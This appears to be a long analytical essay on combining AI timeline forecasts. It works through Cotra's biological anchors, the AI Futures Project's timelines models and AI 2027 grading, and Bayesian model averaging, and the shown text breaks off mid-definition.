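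The hypotheses overlap, so a requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP would fit both the genome and the medium-horizon ones. They are rival ways of estimating one number, and we can only ever observe that number. In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, the economist David Roodman mainly criticized an early draft for its "ecumenical" approach.

Averaging the anchors makes sense if one is right and the others are wrong. If they were independent measurements of the same quantity, a Bayesian would multiply their distributions instead, which gives a narrower result. For two bell curves centred on 10³³ and 10³⁵, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the average has a standard deviation of 2.2 orders of magnitude and the product has one of 1.4. Cotra treated the anchors as competing hypotheses and averaged them, which was the more cautious choice.

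### From computation to dates

To get dates, Cotra projected how much computation developers could afford and how efficiently they could use it. She expected better algorithms to halve the FLOP needed for a given task every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy.

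Together these projections give the growth of *effective computation*, the number of FLOP a developer can afford multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Transformative AI becomes affordable when effective computation reaches the requirement. Combining all the hypotheses gave a 10 percent chance of this by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

Cotra assumed that transformative AI wouldn't arrive this century if the requirement was above the evolution hypothesis. The forecast probability therefore couldn't exceed 90 percent, and the median was the 56th percentile of the six weighted hypotheses (0.5/0.9 = 0.56). In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra described the numbers as "very much in flux" and asked people not to share the headline graphs widely.

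### The error in algorithmic progress

It is too early to score those dates, but the projections behind them can be checked. Alexander did so in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, using a comparison John Crox had made with Epoch AI's data. He found that effective computation had grown about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra had expected 3.6-fold. Cotra had been close on spending and chip prices, but she had left out the growing length of training runs and had expected algorithmic progress to improve efficiency by about 30 percent a year, when the actual figure was about 200 percent.

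A 30 percent improvement multiplies efficiency by 1.3, and a 200 percent improvement multiplies it by 3. On a logarithmic scale, that difference accounts for about three quarters of the total error. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only algorithmic progress raises annual growth from 3.6-fold to about 8.3-fold, which shortens the 22 years to 13.

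Cotra had relied mainly on one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, of image-recognition programs. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match AlexNet, a leading program from 2012, fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers couldn't directly optimise something nobody had built. Later research found that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between tasks, and that it is slower on easy tasks, such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already made most of the obvious improvements. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

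The rate is still hard to estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as how fast the training computation needed for a given capability falls, whether because of better algorithms or better data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly developers learn to match an existing AI model with less computation. Its estimate is about 60-fold a year, compared with Epoch AI's threefold.

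The figure of 3.6 may also be unreliable. Alexander uses the same number for the growth in computation that Epoch AI measured before counting better algorithms. Cotra's own projections for the years after 2025 imply slower growth of about 2.4- to 2.6-fold a year, though she expected spending to rise faster before then. At 2.5-fold a year, growth of twelve orders of magnitude would take 30 years. The projections may therefore have been further off than Alexander's comparison suggests.

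### Why averaging the anchors didn't help

Suppose effective computation starts at A and grows g-fold every year. The time until it reaches a requirement R is

years = (log₁₀ R − log₁₀ A) / log₁₀ g

Each anchor has its own R, but they all share g. The table starts from 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and uses only the median of each hypothesis. It assumes steady growth with no upper limits, so its dates differ from Cotra's.

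| Hypothesis | Orders of magnitude to go | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Short horizon | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| Genome | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| Medium horizon | 11.5 | 21 | 11 |
| Long horizon | 15 | 27 | 15 |
| Evolution | 18 | 32 | 17 |
| Average, using Cotra's weights | 11.5 | 21 | 11 |

If the true growth rate is 10.7, assuming 3.6 makes every wait, and therefore the average, about 85 percent too long. Changing the weights can't fix this, because the wait under each of the six hypotheses is divided by the same log₁₀ g.

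The average is almost the same as the figure for the medium horizon alone, as Alexander also found in the full model. The highest and lowest anchors offset each other, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the forecast. This is partly because the weights happen to balance. Without the long-horizon and evolution hypotheses, the average gap falls from 11.5 to 9.7 orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold growth, that shortens the wait by about three years, much less than the ten-year change from correcting the growth rate.

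Alexander's 2022 review also tested different weights, giving 20 percent to every hypothesis except the genome, which got zero. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, but he had also lowered maximum spending from 1 percent of GDP to 0.1 percent, lowered economic growth from 3 percent to 2 percent, slowed the fall in computing prices and sped up algorithmic progress. In the simplified version above, his weights give an average gap of 11.5 orders of magnitude, the same as Cotra's, so most of the 13-year delay probably came from the other changes.

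In 2022, Alexander was puzzled that four of the six anchors pointed to dates within twenty years of 2050 even though their requirements differed enormously, and he wondered whether this agreement was a sign of truth. The agreement also comes largely from the shared growth rate. When computation grows exponentially, even huge differences in the requirement become modest differences in time. In the table, the evolution requirement is ten trillion times the lifetime requirement, but at 3.6-fold annual growth it takes only 23 more years to reach. The anchors' agreement is therefore weak evidence that the dates are right.

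The training requirement still matters. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (Crox, 2025) updated a later model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Raising the growth of effective computation from about 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year moved the date at which AI could do all economically valuable work from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, judging that AI in late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. That change alone moved the date to 2032, and both together moved it to late 2028. Crox's average across several scenarios was 2030.

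Alexander attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox reached that date only by lowering the requirement too. An error in the requirement can affect several anchors at once. Cotra uses her figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP per second in the genome hypothesis and the three horizon hypotheses, which together have 75 of the 90 points of weight on the anchors. If that figure is ten times too high, most of the forecast shifts in the same direction.

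Averaging Cotra's forecast with forecasts from other models helps only if those models don't share its inputs. Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE both set the training requirement the same way Cotra does, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). A reader of *Draft report on AI timelines* opposed averaging Cotra's date even with a very different forecast, such as one based on economic growth, and preferred to adjust the inputs of Cotra's model. Adjusting the inputs is better when somebody knows which one is wrong. If Cotra's date is ten years too late and another model's is exactly right, an equal average is five years too late, while correcting the input removes the whole error. When nobody knows which input is wrong, averaging with a model that has different inputs offers some protection against the error.

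### Giving shared inputs a range

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had identified the weakness by 2022. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hobbhahn argues that the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress and how long computing prices take to halve. Using a range for each would have widened the forecast.

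In the simplified table, only the lifetime hypothesis is reached within 12 years at 3.6-fold growth, so the probability of affordable transformative AI by 2032 is 5 percent. At 10.7-fold, the short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon hypotheses are reached too, which brings the total to 65 percent. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 had thought rapid algorithmic progress unlikely and given 10.7-fold growth a probability of just 20 percent, whichever anchor was right. The forecast would still have been 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 65 = 17 percent, more than three times as high as with 3.6-fold growth alone.

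In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn forecast that transformative AI would most likely arrive between 2025 and 2040. He adjusted the anchor weights to account for wars, pandemics and economic disruption, which the biological anchors model omits, and told readers to look only at the final distribution because the weights no longer meant much. This can produce a sensible forecast, but a weight that includes the risk of war is no longer the probability that an anchor is right.

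The blogger nostalgebraist made a similar criticism of the model's structure, arguing that despite its detail, it mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, as in Moore's Law. If prices fall for long enough, developers will eventually be able to afford almost any computing requirement. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that the model was still useful because it calculated when the requirement would be met. He added that Cotra's projection of chip prices had turned out to be one of her better ones.

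But nostalgebraist had added, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image recognition, and that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". The largest error was in that forecast. Cotra had provided a spreadsheet that let readers change the inputs, but few people would think to triple the rate of algorithmic progress unless they knew how uncertain it was.

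### The dispute over the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, rejected the method altogether in December 2021. He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar method in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010. Moravec's projection of computing power was almost exactly right, but human-level AI didn't arrive. Yudkowsky argued that AI and brains use computation too differently for one to indicate how much the other needs. For example, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AI to become as capable as a person once it can use 20 watts.

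Holden Karnofsky, who was then running Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take an anchor based on electricity seriously if AI improved reliably as it used more electricity and no better measure existed. AI does improve reliably with more computation. On the blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky also argued that if the trends continued, even the highest requirements would probably become affordable this century. This argument uses the anchors with the highest requirements as a rough upper limit, so it doesn't depend on choosing the right weight for each anchor.

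Yudkowsky's other main objection was that researchers would reach advanced AI through some new approach rather than by making existing methods more efficient. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, answered that new approaches tend to appear once researchers have enough computation to experiment with, so growth in computation is still a good guide to progress.

Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's technical advisers, offered evidence from chess. A team could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computation using modern algorithms, or for less than a thousandth of the cost using modern hardware, so by this measure hardware had mattered more. But he added that if the goal was to play as well as the programs of 2015, better algorithms mattered far more, because old programs couldn't reach that level with any amount of computation. Cotra's estimate of algorithmic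 progress also measured how much less computation new programs needed to match an old one, so it missed much of what new algorithms contribute at the frontier.

Looking back in 2026, Alexander partly defended the method. He argued that AI had advanced mostly through more computation, as Cotra expected, and that no new approach had made her measurements useless. He thought Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI before the 2050s, but that it was coming from the existing approach. The largest change he identified began in about 2024, when developers started having AI models use more computation on each answer, but he thought this change was probably too small to explain much of the error.

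Critics of this partial defence argue that spending more computation on each answer is the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, because it made AI more capable in a way that Cotra's model didn't measure. They also object to treating the fact that the anchors cancel out as a success. If someone's highest and lowest estimates are both absurd, they argue, that should raise doubts about how the person produced all of the estimates, including the middle one.

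The critics are right about the cancellation, which doesn't show whether the medium-horizon estimate is correct. Their case against the whole method is weaker. Cotra divided the forecast into parts, so others could find the largest error and see how much correcting it would change the result, which they couldn't have done with a bare guess of "2052".

### A reserve on one side

Cotra's 10 percent for outcomes beyond the six hypotheses covers only requirements higher than all of them. It could therefore only move the forecast date later, but the largest error turned out to be in the opposite direction.

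Cotra had reason to reserve no probability for very low requirements, since developers had already done training runs of that size. But she also reserved none for the possibility that effective computation would grow faster than expected and reach the requirement early. Epoch AI reports that she thought the model was, if anything, too optimistic about early dates because it left out obstacles such as regulation.

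Yudkowsky thought surprises were more likely to make advanced AI arrive earlier, since a new approach would probably use computation more efficiently. He also considered the possibility that the existing approach might fail and its replacement take decades to find. Moravec's forecast, for example, had been too early. Both kinds of surprise were plausible in 2020, which is a good reason to reserve some probability for each.

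Suppose Cotra had kept her 10 percent for late arrival and set aside another 10 percent for arrival before 2031. The six hypotheses would then have had 80 percent of the probability instead of 90. Their contribution to the forecast for 2031 would have fallen from 10 percent to about 9, and adding the 10 percent set aside for early arrival would have brought the total to about 19 percent. The overall median would have moved from 2052 to about 2049, and only a better estimate of algorithmic progress could have moved it by a decade.

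## Weights set by judgement: the AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project is a group of forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who publish stories about how AI might develop and probability distributions for when it will reach milestones. They revise their forecasts every few months. Most of their weights and many of their other inputs come from their own judgement.

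### A story set in the most likely year

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues imagined AI companies automating coding and then building superintelligence during 2027. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows down. In a note added in November 2025, the team clarified that 2027 had been their modal, or most likely, year and that their medians were somewhat later.

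The most likely year can come well before the median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. Suppose a forecaster gives 5 percent to 2026, 18 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028 and 12 percent to 2029, and spreads the other half thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and the event has a 77 percent chance of happening after 2027.

Scott Alexander described the team's actual distributions in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept the story in 2027 because he still thought that was the most likely year, and because changing the story would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning progress had about a one in five chance of being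 at least that fast.

In an AXRP interview, *50* (2026), Lifland acknowledged that vaguer forecasts are more likely to come true, but thought it valuable to work through a specific future, even an unlikely one. The team's distributions therefore give a probability for the story's date but not for the story itself, which illustrates one fast path and has no weight in any average.

### Two growth curves

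The team's original distributions came from a separate timelines model, which estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder". One of its two methods used METR's measurements of task length, known as time horizons. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent success, chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and calculated how long AI would take to reach it.

The answer depended on the shape of the growth curve. According to titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, each forecaster gave roughly 40 percent to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and roughly 40 percent to a faster curve in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the initial doubling time is T and AI needs n doublings, the waits are

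exponential: T × n

faster than exponential: T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The wait on the faster curve can't exceed T / 0.1, however large n is, which gives a limit of 45 months at the team's central value of 4.5 months for T. The table shows the effect, counting 2,000 working hours as a year and leaving out the model's later adjustment for AI speeding up AI research.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential (months) | Faster curve (months) |
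|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 | 37 |
| 1 trillion years | 53 | 238 | 45 |

Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, and a co-author, Nikola, thought 1.5 months would be enough. This disagreement changes the arrival date by more than two years on the exponential curve but by only eight months on the faster one. With Lifland's threshold and these central values, a superhuman coder arrives within 45 months on the faster curve but not on the exponential one. The probability of arrival by then therefore comes almost entirely from the weight he put on the faster curve.

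A Reddit user showed how odd the results could be by changing the starting horizon in the team's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026. The change had affected the exponential runs but barely altered the faster-than-exponential ones.

titotal also objected that the team had given the 10 percent figure no range. At 5 percent, the longest possible wait would be 90 months, and at 15 percent it would be 30. The team had put weights on two curves but left out most of the uncertainty about how fast the faster one was.

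The forecasters' main argument for the faster curve was that longer tasks may need few extra skills. A person who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may be harder. titotal doubted this because AI learns from examples, and there are far fewer examples of long projects. The team had also argued that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that the shorter delay would make recent progress look faster than it was, and the team withdrew the argument.

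Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and the team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Lifland agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but thought titotal's alternative less plausible. He also argued that a forecast has to include important factors even when nobody has good data on them. By then, his updated model gave a 25 to 40 percent chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. He wrote that the chance would be much lower, though still above 10 percent, for someone confident that growth was not inherently faster than exponential.

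That reply largely confirms titotal's point about how much the choice matters. But Lifland is right that the choice is unavoidable, because extrapolating a plain exponential gives the faster curve a weight of zero. Later data slightly favour the exponential. On the faster curve, the doubling time would have fallen from 4.5 months to about 3.3 after a year. In April 2026 Kokotajlo estimated it at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5, although these estimates are too noisy to settle the question.

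The team replaced the model in December 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. The new model was still very sensitive to the shape of the curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) noted that the AI Futures Model had 33 parameters, and that changing only the one for faster-than-exponential growth could move the forecast for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

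### Three ways to estimate one threshold

In August 2026 the team tried to rely less on that parameter. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an *automated coder* would arrive. They define this as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They used three methods to estimate how much effective computation an automated coder would require.

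- *Task length* extrapolates METR's time horizons until they reach the length the forecaster thinks an automated coder needs.
- *Coding speed-up*, which the team calls uplift, extrapolates how many times faster AI makes the engineers at AI companies.
- *Revenue* extrapolates the leading AI developer's annual revenue as its models improve, up to a level the forecaster guesses would go with an automated coder.

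The AI Futures Project runs the model separately with each method and combines the three distributions in a weighted mixture. Each author chooses their own weights, which the post shows only in a chart. Coding speed-up gets the most weight.

The team also published a simplified version of the speed-up method that readers can check by hand. If AI makes engineers U times as fast, the improvement over working without AI is U − 1, which the team assumes grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The improvement therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028. The table shows the results of varying his inputs.

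| Speed-up now | Doubling time (months) | Speed-up needed | Wait (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 5 | 32 | 25 |
| 1.2 | 5 | 20 | 33 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 20 | 9 |

Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months, which is one of the team's reasons for preferring the method. Forecasters disagree much more about what time horizon or revenue an automated coder would need, and the team isn't sure that any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. The team also expects the improvement in speed to stay closer to an exponential than time horizons will, though time horizons are easier to measure.

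The lower rows of the table show the drawback of that choice, since nobody knows the present speed-up well. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4, which the team thinks is probably exaggerated. The wait is 33 months with METR's higher figure. It is 9 months with the survey's figure and the doubling time that the team derived from such surveys.

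A reader of the post raised the more basic objection that a large speed-up doesn't show that AI can work without people. If AI did 95 percent of the work instantly and humans had to do the rest, engineers would be 20 times as fast, but a company that fired them would finish nothing. The full model deals with this by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. That may well be true, but the speed-up data can't confirm it.

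### Whether the methods agree independently

The three methods gave similar dates, so the choice of weights made little difference. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they implied. He was struck that the methods had "independently" given similar dates, and became slightly more confident in the forecast.

The methods use different evidence. Time horizons come from tests, speed-ups mostly from surveys, and revenue from sales. So if one threshold had been very wrong, its date would probably have differed noticeably from the others.

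But all three methods set the same number in the same model, which then turns that number into a date. If progress speeds up more than the model allows for, all three dates will be too late. The same kind of shared error undermined the biological anchors forecast.

The team had just fixed an error in this shared part of the model. Their old code assumed that AI wasn't yet speeding up AI research. That assumption was becoming less true and would have made the forecast dates too early.

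The same few people also chose the inputs for every method. Kokotajlo set his doubling time of 5 months partly by deferring to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, so the forecasters' estimates are not fully independent. In a footnote, the team acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the output of the simplified speed-up model before setting his inputs for that method.

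Overlap like this greatly reduces the value of agreement. If n estimates each have a standard error of σ, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of their average is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If three estimates each had a standard error of two years and their errors were independent, their average would have a standard error of 1.2 years. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, it would be 1.9 years, hardly better than a single estimate. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but a small increase in confidence, like Kokotajlo's, is about as much as the agreement between the estimates can justify.

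### Adjusting the model's answer

Each forecaster then adjusted the model's output by hand. Lifland moved the predicted date later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. He had done the same with the earlier model, which gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while his own median was 2030. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. This time he made a smaller adjustment because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly. He also thought a shortage of training data might slow progress.

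Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident. It gave an automated coder a 70 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035, and he cut these to 60 and 80 percent. Averaging the model's forecast, with a weight of 0.8, and a much slower forecast, with a weight of 0.2, would have nearly the same effect. If the slower forecast gave 20 and 40 percent for those dates, the averages would be 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60 percent and 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80 percent. Halstead didn't describe his adjustment this way, but that description would show readers what kind of future he was allowing for.

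Halstead did use explicit weights for the time between an automated coder and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model ignores AI's effect on computer chip production, and that effect could rule out very slow transitions. He therefore gave equal weight to each of four limits on the transition's length, namely two years, five years, ten years and no maximum. He also gave a 25 percent chance that unknown obstacles would make the transition last at least six months.

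Adjustments like these can improve a forecast, since forecasters often know about problems they haven't managed to model. But the adjustments are hard to test. Lifland supported his earlier one by saying that 2030 "looks more right", and as of August 2026 nobody knew when a superhuman coder would arrive.

### How the medians moved

The forecasts changed a lot within a year. The table gives published medians for the automated coder and for a harder milestone, a *superhuman AI researcher*, which would fully automate AI research.

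| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change in April mainly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by the model Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one. If time horizons double steadily every four months, that judgement alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

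The November change followed a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

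Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took the report to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model's distributions had put the chance of such a large speedup by November below 4 percent. If the estimate is right, the logarithmic score for that forecast is below ln 0.04, or about −3.2. Changing the weights on the three methods would probably not have helped much, because all three used the model's account of how AI speeds up research. Lifland's and Halstead's August adjustments had also moved their forecasts for the automated coder later, whereas the estimated speedup pointed to an earlier date.

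The team then forecast the superhuman AI researcher in several new ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per unit of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
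| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that have a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method is a form of Bayesian updating. The forecaster runs the model many times to generate possible futures, then discards the runs that don't match the new evidence. But here the evidence was so surprising that the forecast rests on a small and unusual set of runs from a model that the team thinks was wrong. Requiring the runs to match an estimate for May 2026 as well moved the forecast date later.

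All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to automate all white-collar work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, criticises the evidence for the speed-ups. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such trade-offs, the median researcher would have given up only 40 percent of headcount or 30 percent of the team's computation to keep the latest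 models instead of an older one. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Anthropic may also have increased the computation it uses for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration.

Tadepalli also questions an assumption in the AI Futures Model that METR's report can't test. The model treats expert-level AI in every field as one more milestone in AI research. If progress in other fields depends on collecting data in those fields, automating AI research may lead to expert-level AI there much more slowly than the model predicts. This objection applies more to the forecast for all white-collar work than to the one for AI research.

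### Grading the story

The team also uses *AI 2027* to forecast by measuring how fast events are following its scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and estimated progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75 percent in July 2026, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70 to 90 percent.

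They turn a pace into a date by stretching the story's timetable. The story starts in April 2025 and reaches an automated coder 1.75 years later, at the start of 2027. At 75 percent of that pace, it would take 1.75 / 0.75 = 2.3 years, which gives mid-2027. Kokotajlo counted this as further support for an early date and moved his August forecast one month earlier.

The estimated pace depends on how the team weights the predictions. In February, averaging by category gave 58 to 66 percent, while averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. The automated coder would arrive in about April 2028 at 58 percent and in about May 2027 at 84 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, which keeps a topic from counting for more just because the story makes many predictions about it.

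Some of the story's events can't be included in an average. The early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", was close to what happened. In the mid-2026 section, China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a high priority, which the team thinks has not happened. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same pattern in Kokotajlo's earlier story *What 2026 Looks Like*, whose technical forecasts mostly held up while its political ones mostly did not.

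Grading the story can show that the forecasters understood the direction and rough speed of technical progress, but not whether their probabilities were right, because a single story doesn't contain any. They had expected progress to be slower than in the story, so slower progress isn't evidence against their distributions. Testing the weights would require many forecasts from each method, with known outcomes.

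The first year and a half of the story also cannot validate its second half, in which AI does most of the research and progress speeds up sharply. Stretching the timetable assumes that real progress lags the story by the same proportion throughout. In August, progress on the team's overall measure was still behind the story, but in November they estimated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of it.

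### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Until August 2026 the team had not settled whether its forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Its documents implied that they did, but some forecasters had assumed they did not. All the forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. They are therefore forecasts for one scenario, and anyone who wants an overall probability has to weight that scenario against the others.

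Suppose AI has a 50 percent chance of automating all white-collar work before 2028 if nobody slows it down, and a 5 percent chance if there is a major slowdown. If the probability of a major slowdown is 0.4, the overall chance is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 5 = 32 percent. The team's November post states that its forecast is conditional on nobody slowing AI down, but its title says that the intelligence explosion looks like it "Will Happen in 2027 After All", which many readers will take as an overall forecast.

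By the autumn of 2026, companies had begun to discuss slowing down and to act on it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. At the end of November, he announced that Anthropic was delaying a pretraining run by six weeks and, as an experiment, would wait 14 days before using new frontier models for capabilities research.

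Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the team's model to estimate the effects. The median delays were:

| Measure | Superhuman AI researcher | AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI research becomes automated | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

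The six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. Measures with such small effects make little difference to a forecast that is uncertain by years. An industry-wide pause or an international agreement, both of which the team advocates, could make the forecast wrong by many years.

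Leaving slowdowns out is defensible, because these forecasters have a better record on technology than on politics, and people deciding whether to slow AI down need to know what would happen otherwise. But it makes the forecasts harder to score. If a government stops a large training run in 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher appears, nobody will know for certain whether the forecast was wrong or its condition wasn't met.

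## Bayesian model averaging and stacking

The AI Futures Project's forecasters set most of their weights by judgement. When several models have made forecasts whose outcomes are now known, a forecaster can calculate weights from that record. *Bayesian model averaging* weights each model by the probability, given the data, that it is the true one. *Stacking* chooses the weights that give the combined forecast the best score on data not used to fit the models. The two methods can produce very different forecasts from the same models and data, especially when none of the models is true.

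### How averaging settles on one model

To use Bayesian model averaging, a forecaster gives each model a prior, which is their credence that it is the true model before they see the data. They then apply Bayes' rule to get the weights, which sum to 1:

weightₖ = priorₖ × P(data | model k) / Σⱼ priorⱼ × P(data | model j)

Suppose a coin lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses, and the forecaster has two models: model A, in which every toss has a 0.4 chance of heads, and model B, in which the chance is 0.7. The probability of the observed sequence is 0.4⁵⁰ × 0.6⁵⁰ = 0.24⁵⁰ under A and 0.7⁵⁰ × 0.3⁵⁰ = 0.21⁵⁰ under B. The first is about 794 times as large as the second. If the two models have equal priors, A gets a weight of 794/795, or about 0.999, and the combined forecast is about a 0.4 chance of heads on the next toss.

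That is a strange forecast for a coin that has come up heads half the time. A doesn't fit the data well, because if it were true, fewer than 3 percent of runs would have 50 heads or more. But B fits much worse, and the weights depend only on how the models compare with each other.

The table shows what happens as the tosses accumulate, with heads always making up half of them.

| Tosses | Odds on A against B | Weight on A | Forecast |
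|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 to 1 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 3.8 to 1 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 28 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 794 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.40 |

The forecast starts out about right and gets worse with more data. Each additional pair of one head and one tail multiplies the odds on A by 0.24/0.21, or about 1.14, so even a small advantage compounds. If a model's logarithmic score is better than its rival's by 0.01 per observation, the odds on it grow by a factor of about 22,000 over 1,000 observations. The priors soon stop mattering much. A forecaster who initially gave A a 1 percent chance would give it 89 percent after the 100 tosses.

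The computer scientist Thomas Minka explained this behaviour in a 2000 note, *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*. The weights express doubt about which single model produced all the data. They don't describe a coin that behaves partly like A and partly like B. More data reduce the doubt, so the method eventually selects one model.

A forecaster who thinks such a coin is possible has to include it as a separate model. Suppose a third model gives heads a 0.5 chance, and all three start with equal priors. After the 100 tosses, the new model has a weight of about 0.89, A has most of the rest, and the forecast is 0.49. Model averaging works well here because one of the models now fits.

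### When the truth is not on the list

Statisticians have names for these different situations, where M stands for the list of models. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, define them as follows:

- *M-closed*: the true model is on the list, but nobody knows which one it is.
- *M-complete*: the true model is not on the list. The forecaster has a model they do believe, but uses the listed ones because they are easier to calculate with or explain.
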